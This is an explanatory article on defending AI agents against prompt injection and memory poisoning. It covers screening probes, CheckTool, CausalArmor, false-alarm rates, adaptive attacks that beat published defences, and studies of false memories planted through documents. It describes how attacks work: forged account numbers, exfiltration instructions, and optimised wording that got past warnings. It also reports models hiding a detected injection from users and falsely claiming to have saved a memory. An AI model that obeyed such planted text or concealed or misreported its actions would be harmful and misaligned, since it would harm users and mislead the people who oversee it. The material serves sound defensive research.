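A probe is a classifier that uses the agent model's internal activations while the model reads. Probes need less compute than other classifiers and add little delay, and in standard tests they distinguish moments with an injection from clean ones well. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) explains why those tests can mislead. The harmless examples usually come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so a probe can score well by learning where in a conversation injections tend to appear, or how long the tool results are. In comparisons of poisoned tool results with clean copies and harmless look-alikes,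 probes with the standard training flagged most of the harmless cases.

A team can reduce this problem by collecting its own agent's tool results after all conversion and adding test injections to copies of them. Each poisoned copy then has a clean original with the same length, format and position. A classifier that can't tell the two apart hasn't learned to detect injections.

### Asking a second model: CheckTool

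A language model can judge a passage with more understanding than a small classifier, but it takes about a second per item. At the earlier example's 400,000 items a day, that adds up to 111 hours of model time. One way to use a second model is to ask it directly whether the text contains an injection. CheckTool, the other half of Yu and colleagues' method, tests what the text makes a model do:

1. The harness gives the tool result to a model and watches whether the model tries to call a tool.
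2. If it doesn't, the harness treats the result as safe and passes it to the agent.
3. If it does, the harness either rejects the result or sends it back to the model with the name of the tool, asking the model to remove whatever prompted the call.
4. The agent receives the cleaned text.

In the supplier example, an email saying that paper prices will rise in March should not trigger a call, but one telling the reader to forward the firm's bank statements probably would. The harness must record the call attempted at step 1 without carrying it out, and could then remove the instruction before the assistant writes its summary.

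When Yu and colleagues ran ParseData and then CheckTool, the average attack success rate fell to between 0.1% and 0.3%, far lower than with the other defences they compared. But agents also completed much less of their ordinary work.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, ParseData and CheckTool |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.5% | 45.4% |

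Much of the performance Qwen3-32B lost with no attack under way was due to CheckTool, which mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted information the agent needed. Ordinary emails can look like triggers because they often ask for something, such as a reply or a meeting. CheckTool also can't detect a false account number, because the number doesn't prompt an extra tool call. Yu and colleagues tested only three fixed attack templates, so the near-zero attack success rates don't apply to an attacker who knows about the check.

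### Checking only when it matters: CausalArmor

To avoid cleaning every tool result, *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) waits until the agent proposes a risky action. It then measures whether the user's request or a piece of outside content did more to produce that action.

1. The agent proposes an action. If it only reads or searches, the harness carries it out. If it is on a list of privileged actions, such as sending, writing or executing, the check begins.
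2. A smaller model calculates the probability of the proposed action given the full context. It repeats the calculation without the user's request, and then without each tool result in turn.
3. The harness flags any tool result whose removal lowers the probability more than removing the user's request does.
4. A language model removes instructions from the flagged results while trying to keep the facts. It knows the user's request and which tool the agent wanted to call.
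5. The harness replaces the agent's own written reasoning after the first flagged result with a placeholder.
6. The agent chooses again from the cleaned context, and the harness carries out the new choice without repeating the check.

Let *Y* be the proposed action, *C* the context, and |*Y*| the number of tokens in the action. The influence of a part *X* of the context is

Δ(*X*) = [log P(*Y* | *C*) − log P(*Y* | *C* without *X*)] / |*Y*|.

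With *U* as the user's request, the harness flags a tool result *S* when

Δ(*S*) > Δ(*U*) − τ.

The developer chooses the margin τ. The standard setting is 0, and a larger value flags more results.

Suppose the supplier assistant proposes a 20-token action that would forward the firm's bank statements to a stranger. The action's log probability is −4 with the full context, −6 without the user's request and −44 without one of the emails. The request's influence is 2/20 = 0.1 and the email's is 40/20 = 2, so the harness flags the email. Now suppose the user has asked the assistant to reply to a supplier, and the proposed action is again 20 tokens long. Its log probability is −4 with the full context, −44 without the request and −24 without the supplier's email. The request's influence is 2 and the email's is 1, so the harness doesn't flag the email at τ = 0. It would flag it at τ = 1.5, because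 1 is greater than 2 − 1.5.

Step 5 addresses a problem that cleaning alone can miss. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a landlord's notice contained a false claim that the agent had to make a payment before it could read the full file. The harness removed the claim, but the agent had already written in its reasoning that the payment was necessary, and it still paid. The average attack success rate was 1.75% without step 5 and 0.29% with it.

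Kim and colleagues compared several kinds of defence on AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro. The attack figures below are averages over their three attack templates.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Time, no attack (undefended = 1) | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 90.0% | 6.5% |
| Repeating the user's request | 92.8% | 1.16 | 89.6% | 4.4% |
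| DeBERTa detector, a trained classifier | 58.8% | 1.04 | 56.2% | 3.5% |
| PIGuard, a trained classifier | 65.0% | 1.06 | 29.0% | 0.7% |
| PromptArmor, a model that cleans every tool result | 77.3% | 1.78 | 83.6% | 0.2% |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 87.7% | 0.1% |

The classifiers were fast but blocked so much that the agent failed many ordinary tasks. CausalArmor kept most of the agent's usefulness, but its 6-point loss is still noticeable for a defence that is supposed to avoid interfering when there is no attack.

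Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the chance that an attack succeeds during a task:

*T* × *m* × e^−(β + γ)

Here *T* is the number of steps and *m* the number of possible malicious actions. β measures how strongly the model prefers the right action without the cleaned content, and γ measures how much the cleaned content favours the right action over a malicious one. With 20 steps, five malicious actions and β + γ = 10, the limit is about 0.5%. But the formula assumes that cleaning has worked, so it can't be used as evidence that cleaning is effective.

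An attacker might also spread an instruction over many tool results so that none has much influence alone. Kim and colleagues think this is hard, because some passage usually has to trigger the final action, but they don't rule it out. The check also runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, so it doesn't run when the user asks for a summary and a poisoned email makes that summary false.

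### The false-alarm sum

The earlier estimate was that 3.2 of the 400,000 items an agent service reads in a day are injected. Suppose a screen catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items.

True alarms: 3.2 × 0.9 ≈ 2.9 a day

False alarms: 400,000 × 0.01 ≈ 4,000 a day

Only about one alarm in 1,400 is real. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add one true alarm every three days and leave the 4,000 false ones. At the small firm's 800 items a day, the same screen would raise eight false alarms daily. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* also makes the general point that a detector needs a very low false alarm rate, because harmless traffic is so much more common than attacks.

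If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless items and its errors are independent, a task involving 40 such items has a 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one false alarm. At the one-in-five rate from *Passing the Test You Trained On*, almost every task would have at least one.

How low the rate has to be depends on what happens after an alarm.

| Use of the alarms | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | False alarms a day |
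|---|---|---|
| The harness blocks flagged items and may wrongly interrupt 1% of tasks | 1 in 4,000 | 100 |
| A person reviews about 40 alarms a day | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| A person reviews alarms, and half of them must be real | 1 in 139,000 | 3 |

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is a hundred times lower than the 1% in the example. To be 95% confident that a screen's true rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team would need to run about 30,000 harmless items through it without a single false alarm, and many public test sets are far too small for this.

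Two screens in a row can help. If a fast classifier flags 1% of 400,000 daily items and a slower model then clears 99% of the false alarms, about 40 false alarms remain. If each screen catches 90% of real injections, about 2.6 of the 3.2 injections each day reach a reviewer. The slower model reads only 4,000 items, which takes a little over an hour of model time instead of the 111 hours needed to read them all. This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

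When someone is actively attacking an entry point, a much larger share of its alarms will be real. Counting alarms separately for each entry point and sender makes an attack easier to notice. Ten alarms in one morning may not deserve attention when they are spread across the whole service, but they do when they all come from one new sender.

### What to do when a screen flags something

The harness can block the item, cut out the suspicious passage, warn the model, or ask the user. This choice matters as much as the screen's accuracy because it determines how much harm each mistake does.

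Blocking keeps all of the flagged text from the agent, including the part the user needed. This is why task completion with PIGuard fell from 65% without attacks to 29% with them in Kim and colleagues' test, even though the attacks failed. In *MINE*, two defences kept attack success low by discarding the whole document, and on short documents the model then answered only 6.2% and 9.8% of questions correctly. An attacker can also stop agents from reading a shared document by adding a suspicious sentence to it. Blocking suits content the task can do without, such as one search result among ten.

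Cutting out the passage preserves more of the user's work. PromptArmor and CausalArmor both do this, and in Kim and colleagues' test the agent still completed more than 80% of its tasks under attack. But the model doing the cutting has to read the attack, and it may remove too little or too much. The harness should tell the user when it removes something, and keep the original so that a person can see what was removed.

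Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, responds to suspected attacks with warnings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before they enter the agent's context. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the harness passes it on with a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. When a second agent finishes delegated work, a classifier reviews what it did. If the classifier flags a problem, the results are kept, with a warning added.

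A false alarm then does little harm, because the agent still has the text and can carry on. Warnings therefore best suit a screen with an error rate near 1%. However, the poisoned text stays in the context, and the warning only adds text to counter it. Anthropic doesn't report what share of attacks the probe catches, and it relies on a separate check of the agent's actions as a second layer.

People stop reading approval questions when they are asked too often. Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic, and users of a service with 4,000 false alarms a day would learn to accept even more. Questions work better when they are rare and specific. The harness could ask "This invoice gives a different account number from the one on file. Have you confirmed the change with the supplier?" rather than "This email may contain an injection. Continue?", so that the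 user knows what to check. The harness should fill in the account numbers from its own records, because a misled agent may describe the situation wrongly.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the success rates so far come from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks came from automated search, models trained to attack, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

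| Defence against injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifies text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
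| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 96% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta-SecAlign, the model that also did well in INFUSE. The result for MELON is a bad sign for CheckTool, which also looks at what a model does with a tool result outside the user's task. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Combining several screens didn't stop the attacks either.

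The attackers could try many times, and the automated search against the classifiers received each classifier's confidence score as feedback. A stranger emailing a small firm would lack these advantages, but could buy or download many of the same products and practise in private. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful against crude or opportunistic attacks, which make up most of those found on the public web.

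Later work has confirmed the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though it is not always as large. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

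Kim and colleagues report that CausalArmor cut an attacking model's success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while ordinary task completion fell only from 73.6% to 71%. The attacking model read the conversation and tailored its injections to it, but it didn't adapt to CausalArmor, so the test doesn't address the objection that Nasr and colleagues raised.

The clearest progress has been in the models themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models now resist nearly all fixed attacks and most of those from human competitions. The paper's own attack used 16 cooperating agents with up to 320 attempts per scenario. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without external screens, resisted it in 66% of 100 scenarios, compared with 1% to 10% for three older Gemini models and 1% for three leading open-weight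 models.

The attacker's goals in that test were arbitrary tool calls, often harmless, so a model might more firmly resist a request to steal money. But the best available model failed in a third of scenarios when the attacker had enough attempts. Stronger attacking models also succeeded more often, so a defence that holds this year may fail when attackers get a better model. Within 150 attempts, older Gemini models broke almost none of Argon's scenarios, while a second copy of Argon broke 13%.

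Limiting attempts would therefore help. A harness can count flagged items from each sender and, after the first few, stop automatically reading that sender's messages. It can also withhold scores and detailed reasons for a rejection from anyone outside the firm, because an attacker could use them to see which revision came closest to passing.

### A plan for the supplier assistant

Removal and extraction can protect most of the supplier assistant's entry points better than a classifier can. The main exception is the email body, because anyone can write to it and the assistant needs most of its text to summarize it.

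| Entry point | Before the model reads it | If something looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Email body | Drop text that a reader couldn't see, label the rest with the sender's address from the mail server, run a classifier, and send only flagged emails to a second model | Cut the passage and tell the user |
| Sender and attachment names | Limit length and characters, or substitute "attachment 1" | Use the substitute |
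| PDF or image of an invoice | Extract the amount, date and account number, and withhold the original | Ask the user about any change of account |
| Linked web page | Fetch it once and extract only the terms the task needs | Block it and continue without it |
| Error messages | Replace the server's text with a fixed message for each error code | Stop after repeated errors |
| Tool descriptions | Load only the tools the task needs, with text that a person has approved | Refuse to load a changed description |
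| Reply from a second agent | Require fixed fields and keep the label of the least trusted source | Reject replies that don't fit |

Labels and standing instructions belong on everything in the first column, since they are easy to add and stop many crude attacks. The second model is worth running on flagged emails, but running it on every error message or file name would add delay for little gain. Saved notes need one check when the assistant writes them and another when it loads them.

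## How a poisoned document becomes a stored memory

In the supplier example, the assistant read the poisoned PDF and saved a note in its own words, which led to the harm three weeks later. The assistant had to save the false account number, load the note in a later session, and rely on it. Any of these steps can fail, and how often they do depends heavily on how the agent writes and loads its memories.

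### Two designs for saving memories

In one common design, the harness gives the model a memory tool, and the model calls it when something seems worth keeping. ChatGPT and Claude both have such tools. When the model decides what to save, the PDF is in its context alongside the user's request, so text planted in the PDF can influence that decision just as it can influence a payment.

In the other design, a separate program called an external memory manager reads the conversation afterwards and extracts facts to keep. Mem0, an open-source memory system, is a popular example. The model that answers the user has no memory tool, so planted text must reach the manager to be stored, and how easily it does so depends on what the manager reads. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a manager that received only the user's request and the model's reply, not the document.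 Planted text was stored only if the model repeated it in the reply and the manager then extracted it.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems that received a fuller record of each session, including tool results, so the planted text reached them directly. Four of the systems stored at least part of it in at least about 98% of runs. Mem0 did so in 60.8%, possibly because it reduces each session to short facts. A developer who uses a separate memory manager should therefore check whether its input includes tool results. Leaving them out stops planted text from reaching the manager directly, but the agent then remembers only what came up in the conversation itself.

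Agents also write memories at times that have little to do with the user's request. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes agents that summarise a long session when the context fills up, then store the summary. An attacker can make a claim more likely to be stored by repeating it, because the summarising model treats repetition as a sign of importance. Some agents also save a finished task as a procedure, which may include a step the attacker suggested.

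The same paper compared two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw, both running on gpt-oss-120b. HERMES saves more freely, and it stored the attacker's instruction in 66.7% of tests, compared with 34.3% for OpenClaw. The gap was widest when the planted text stated a false claim, such as an invented company policy, instead of giving a command. HERMES stored such claims in 64.5% of tests and OpenClaw in 8.3%.

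### Why the later session looks clean

A stored memory can differ from the planted text. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory systems summarise, filter and rewrite what they receive. This is why the supplier assistant's note kept no trace of the PDF or its sender.

The harness then loads the note into a part of the context that the model has good reason to trust. HERMES inserts its saved memories into the developer's standing instructions at the start of each session, and ChatGPT puts every stored memory into the context. A stranger's sentence now appears alongside facts about the user. Even a filter that screens tool results may never check the note, because no tool returned it.

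### Writing, retrieval and use

Early research on memory poisoning assumed an attacker with more access than someone who can only give the agent a document to read. *AgentPoison* (2024) assumed that the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory or document collection. MINJA (2025) dropped that assumption, but its attacker had to interact with the agent over several turns. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that a realistic attacker has neither kind of access and must work through the emails, documents and calendar events that the agent reads.

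Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who controls one document and takes no part in any later session. The attacker wants the assistant to store a particular false memory, *m*. Three things then have to happen. In the formulas below, *W* is the process that writes memories, *R* is the process that retrieves them, and *G* is the model that generates the answer.

**Writing.** The user asks a question *q* about the poisoned document *d*, and the system saves the false memory to its existing store *M*:

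*m* ∈ *W*(*q*, *d*, *M*)

The store then becomes *M*′, which contains the old memories and the new one.

**Retrieval.** In a later session the user makes a new request, *U*′, and the system loads the false memory:

*m* ∈ *R*(*U*′, *M*′)

**Use.** The model produces an answer or action *y* from the new request and the retrieved memories, and *y* serves the attacker's goal:

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

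Each stage gets a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attack as a whole scores

*I*(writing) × *I*(retrieval) × *I*(use),

which is 1 only when all three stages succeed.

An attacker can prepare a false memory for retrieval much as they would prepare a poisoned document to be retrieved from a collection. Pulipaka and colleagues had a model reword each false memory so that its embedding moved closer to those of questions the user might ask later. A second model rejected any rewording that changed the meaning.

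### How often the models saved a false memory

The researchers paired documents with false memories to make 700 cases. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court decisions, emails, patents and program code. In 500 cases the goal was to change how an assistant talks to the user (a behaviour goal), for example through a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand, holds a political view or owes money. In the other 200 the goal was to change what an agent does (an action goal), for example by making it send backups to the attacker's server or leave a clause out of every contract.

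The attack reused one piece of wording in every document. To find it, the researchers had one model propose versions and another explain why they failed against a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash. They then used two older Claude models to choose the best version. None of the six models in the final test were used in this search. A memory write counted as successful only if a judge model found that the saved memory kept the attacker's meaning.

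| Model | Behaviour goals, memory tool | Action goals, memory tool | Behaviour goals, separate manager | Action goals, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |

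The separate manager lowered every rate, because two models had to fail instead of one. How much it helps depends on the manager. In a smaller test that paired each of the six models with five managers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acting as managers, saved the false memory in 24.3% and 63.8% of cases. The table's figures come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, so a stricter manager would probably have lowered the rates further.

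The harness mattered as much as the model. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed how each company presents documents and memories to its model, partly from leaked instructions, and tried three of the models in each other's harnesses. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 97% of cases in the GPT-style harness, 3% in the Claude-style harness and 1% in the Gemini-style harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 36% in its own harness to 77% in the GPT-style one. It kept some of its resistance to action goals there, at 56% compared with 94% for GPT-5.5. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's write rate in one product will hold in another.

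Successful attacks are often blatant. In a test of 20 wordings, GPT-5.4 saved the false memory 97.5% of the time when the planted text contained an open request to save it, but only 8.3% of the time when it contained just a hint. Screening documents for such requests could therefore help. But HERMES often stored facts that came with no request to save them, so an agent with looser instructions about what to remember may save a false memory unprompted.

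Users would rarely have learned that someone had tried to plant a memory. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing, it told the user about the planted request in 41.9% of cases for behaviour goals and 61.2% for action goals. The other models mostly just answered the user's question. Kimi-K2.6 sometimes identified a suspicious instruction in the document in its private reasoning but didn't mention it to the user.

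### Related and unrelated questions

To measure the later stages, the researchers put false memories directly into the store and opened a new session without the document. Half of the later requests were on a related subject. A separate model chose which memories to load. The action tests ran in a simulated workspace modelled on OpenClaw, with files for the agent to work on.

| Measure, range across six models | Related request | Unrelated request |
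|---|---|---|
| Behaviour goals: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Behaviour goals: memory used, once in context | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Action goals: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Action goals: memory used, once in context | 60–89% | 6–17% |

A false memory works best when it looks like helpful background. If the user asks for a contract and the agent has a stored preference for leaving out the liability clause, following the preference looks like good service. The same memory has little bearing on an unrelated request, such as planning a holiday.

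The low retrieval rates for unrelated requests depend on a model choosing the memories. A simpler system loads a fixed number of memories whose embeddings are closest to the request, even if the match is poor. When the researchers tested this with stores of 40 to 60 memories, loading only five, the system retrieved 98% to 99% of the false action memories for unrelated requests. Work instructions apparently have similar embeddings even when they concern different jobs.

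Memories designed to leak data were among the hardest to plant, but the agents acted on them more often than on any other kind. Every model followed them in at least 44% of tests across related and unrelated requests combined. It is therefore safer to stop the attack by refusing to save such a memory than to rely on the agent to recognise it later.

### From stage rates to overall risk

For GPT-5.5 on action goals with related requests, multiplying the three published rates gives

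91.5% × 96% × 79% ≈ 69%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the same cases through all three stages and got

79% × 98.7% × 83.3% ≈ 65%.

The two calculations differ because the rates in the first come from different groups of cases. The 91.5% covers all 200 action goals, while the 96% and 79% come from memories that the researchers placed in the store themselves, whether or not the attack could have written them. In the second calculation, each rate covers only cases that succeeded at the previous stage. The attack wrote 79 of 100 memories, and the model used the retrieved ones slightly more often than in the separate test. The higher use rate partly offset the lower write rate, so the rough calculation was close to the measured result.

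A model may often act on a false memory already in its context even when the full attack rarely succeeds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the false action memories in its context when the request was related. But the attack rarely got such a memory saved, and the full chain of saving, retrieving and using it succeeded in only 3 of 100 cases. That is too few to estimate how often a saved memory is retrieved and used. Sonnet did worse on behaviour goals, where the full chain succeeded 52% of the time. Across the five models in this part of the study, the full chain succeeded with related requests in 41% to 73.9% of cases for behaviour goals and 3% to 66% for action goals.

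The 65% also assumes that the user opens a poisoned document and later asks about a related subject. For unrelated requests, GPT-5.5's overall rate was 2%, or 11% when the harness loaded every memory. If one later request in ten were related, the average risk per request would be

0.1 × 65% + 0.9 × 2% ≈ 8%.

On the other hand, the attacker needs only one successful write, and the memory then gets another chance with every request. Once GPT-5.5 had saved a false memory, a related request triggered it about 82% of the time. If two related requests were independent chances, the probability that at least one would go wrong is

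79% × (1 − 0.18²) ≈ 76%.

With more requests, this figure would approach 79%, the share of attacks that got a memory saved. Lowering that share therefore protects every later session.

### What happens over many sessions

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sessions. They built 93 sequences of office tasks, each 3 to 35 sessions long, and planted one poisoned tool result in the first session. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then continued with ordinary work. They also used a model to improve the planted text for each memory system through practice runs. Except in the storage column, the rates below are shares of all later tasks, including those that followed a failed write, so they don't need to be multiplied by the storage rate.

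| Memory system | Stored the basic text | Retrieved it in later tasks | Attacker's goal met in later tasks, basic text | Same, improved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Graphiti stored the planted text almost every time but retrieved it much less often than A-MEM did. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti kept the instruction word for word in its record of the session, but its search returned only short facts that left the instruction out. Someone checking the store would have found what looked like a serious problem, although it hardly affected the agent's work.

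Testing only the first session can instead understate an attack's success. With the improved text, the agent using Graphiti carried out the attacker's goal immediately in 4.3% of runs, but in 30.1% of runs it did so in at least one later session.

When an agent acted on a false memory, the memory system often recorded that session too, creating a new entry with the same instruction. Deleting the original entry would have left these copies in place. With the improved text, 63% of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved poisoned content retrieved at least one such copy.

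These tests started with an empty store, which gave the planted text little competition. Yang and colleagues also ran longer, more varied sequences after loading about 50 harmless earlier conversations. In those runs, the attack succeeded in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, though, it succeeded at least once in 45.2% of runs.

### Telling the model not to save

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to follow a document's instructions to save memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a short warning, markers around the document with a reminder after it, and both together. They also tried longer instructions written by GEPA, a program that uses a model to study failed attempts and revise the instructions. The final version told the model to save something only when the user's own typed request asked for it.

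They then made the attack adaptive by repeating the search for wording with each defence switched on. The table lists the write rate for the original attack first, then for the adaptive one. All the figures are for behaviour goals and models with a memory tool.

| Model | Short warning | Optimised instructions | Markers | Warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 1.8 / 2.6% |
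| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2% | 0 / 2.6% | 69.6 / 84.0% | 16.0 / 26.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% | 68.2 / 56.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |

No defence worked on every model. The short warning stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. With the optimised instructions, Kimi-K2.6 saved only 6.2% of the false memories at first, but 64.6% when the attack changed. GEPA had optimised the instructions using an earlier version of Kimi, so a lack of exposure to that model family doesn't explain the failure.

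Even the low figures for markers on Kimi-K2.6 depended on where the attack was placed in the document. In a separate test with 100 documents for each kind of goal, a variant of the adaptive attack got behaviour memories saved 3% of the time when it was at the end of the document and 53% to 61% of the time when it was inside the body. A team that tests this defence with planted text in only one place could badly overestimate how well it works.

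The warning and the optimised instructions did little harm to ordinary use. The models called the memory tool in 839 of 840 tests where a user directly asked them to remember something. But none of those requests came with a document, so the tests don't cover a user who asks the assistant to remember a supplier's details from an attached file. Those details may be false even though the user authorised the save.

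Pulipaka and colleagues also tried having a second model scan each document for planted instructions and mark where they began and ended, so the harness could cut them out. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the poisoned documents, located the planted text in about 96% of them, and raised no false alarms. The test used 20 fixed templates and did not include an attacker who knew about the scanner. The collections also held only 900 documents, so the true false alarm rate could still be about 1 in 300.

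Another approach trained probes on the internal activations of open models, using 125 documents with and without planted text. The best probes ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. This result didn't depend much on the position of the planted text, which is one shortcut that can make probes look better than they are. The method needs access to a model's activations, so developers who can reach the model only through a company's interface can't use it.

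### Live products and real attempts

The laboratory setups were reconstructions, so the researchers also uploaded poisoned documents to four companies' websites. For each product, they used 25 attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory.

| Product | False memory saved |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 25 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 22 of 25 |
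| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 25 |

The researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, so these numbers aren't the products' failure rates. Claude's 24 out of 25 is consistent with its resisting most action goals in the main test. The results do show that the reconstructions were realistic enough for the attacks to carry over to the products. Gemini sometimes reported that it had saved a memory when none appeared in the user's list.

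Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants for advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts that tried to make an assistant remember a business as a trusted source or favour it later. The prompts came from 31 real companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that add buttons with such prompts to a website.

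Unlike the poisoned PDF, these attempts put the instruction in the user's own prompt, where an input screen could have inspected it. A button labelled "Summarize with AI" opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company. A rule that allows saves only when the user's prompt asks for them would have let this through, unless the harness also recorded that the prompt came from a link.

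Microsoft's findings are good evidence that businesses want to influence what assistants remember, but Microsoft doesn't say how many of the 50 prompts changed an assistant's memory. It reports that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in Copilot.

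## Checking stored memory when it is written, retrieved and used

A poisoned memory can do harm in every later session, so it makes sense to try to stop the agent from saving it. But a record can look harmless when the agent saves it and still do harm when the agent uses it. A check at the time of saving will miss some of these records, so the harness also needs to check memories when it retrieves them and before the agent acts on them.

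### What a check on writing misses

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) sorts memory attacks into three levels by how much of the harm is visible when the agent saves the record.

- **One harmful record.** An attacker gets the agent to save a false claim that the company's software service has moved to an address the attacker controls.
- **Several records that do harm together.** One record says that the company has two deployment environments, another that the new one is faster, and another gives the new one's address, which belongs to the attacker. An agent that later looks for the faster environment combines them.
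- **A record that does harm only in a certain situation.** A record tells the agent to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside address. Nothing happens until someone asks for that report.

The benchmark's 1,227 cases were run on ten models and three memory store designs. A response counts as corrupted if it matches what the attacker wanted. Ordinary accuracy is the share of correct responses when the store has not been poisoned.

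| Defence | One harmful record | Several together | Certain situation | All cases | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% | 94.40% |
| Consistency check on writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 93.71% |
| Weighting by source reliability on retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% | 93.98% |
| Combined defences | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.7% | 93.77% |

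The consistency check prevented about nine-tenths of the corruption from single harmful records, but only 56% from sets of records and 64% from situational records. Weighting records by their source had almost no effect on the success of single records but cut that of sets by two-thirds, probably because a set works only if the agent retrieves every record in it. The combined defense used checks at both stages and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point.

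These attacks were fixed in advance, so 10.7% is probably too low for an attacker who knows the defences. But a better check when memory is written could catch some of what this one missed. For example, the record about the month-end report is plainly an instruction to email an outsider, and a rule against storing such instructions could reject it immediately.

### Finding the record that caused the harm

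Gao and colleagues also measured how much each record contributed to a bad response. They removed a record from the retrieved set, ran the same request again and compared the two responses. Let *r* be the response with every record present, *r*₋ᵢ the response without record *i*, and *d* the difference between two responses. The influence of record *i* is

Δᵢ = *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢ).

For records that work together, they also removed two at once and calculated

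Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − *d*(*r*, *r*₋ᵢⱼ).

Suppose *d* is 1 when a removal turns a harmful response into a harmless one, and 0 when it changes nothing. If an attack needs both records, removing either one stops it, and so does removing both. Ω is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which shows that the records depend on each other. If the store holds two copies of the same false claim, removing just one changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both stops the attack. Ω is then 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. An investigator who removed only one record at a time would wrongly conclude that neither copy caused the harm.

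The researchers measured a situational record's influence in an ordinary context and again in the situation that triggers it. A large difference indicates a dormant record.

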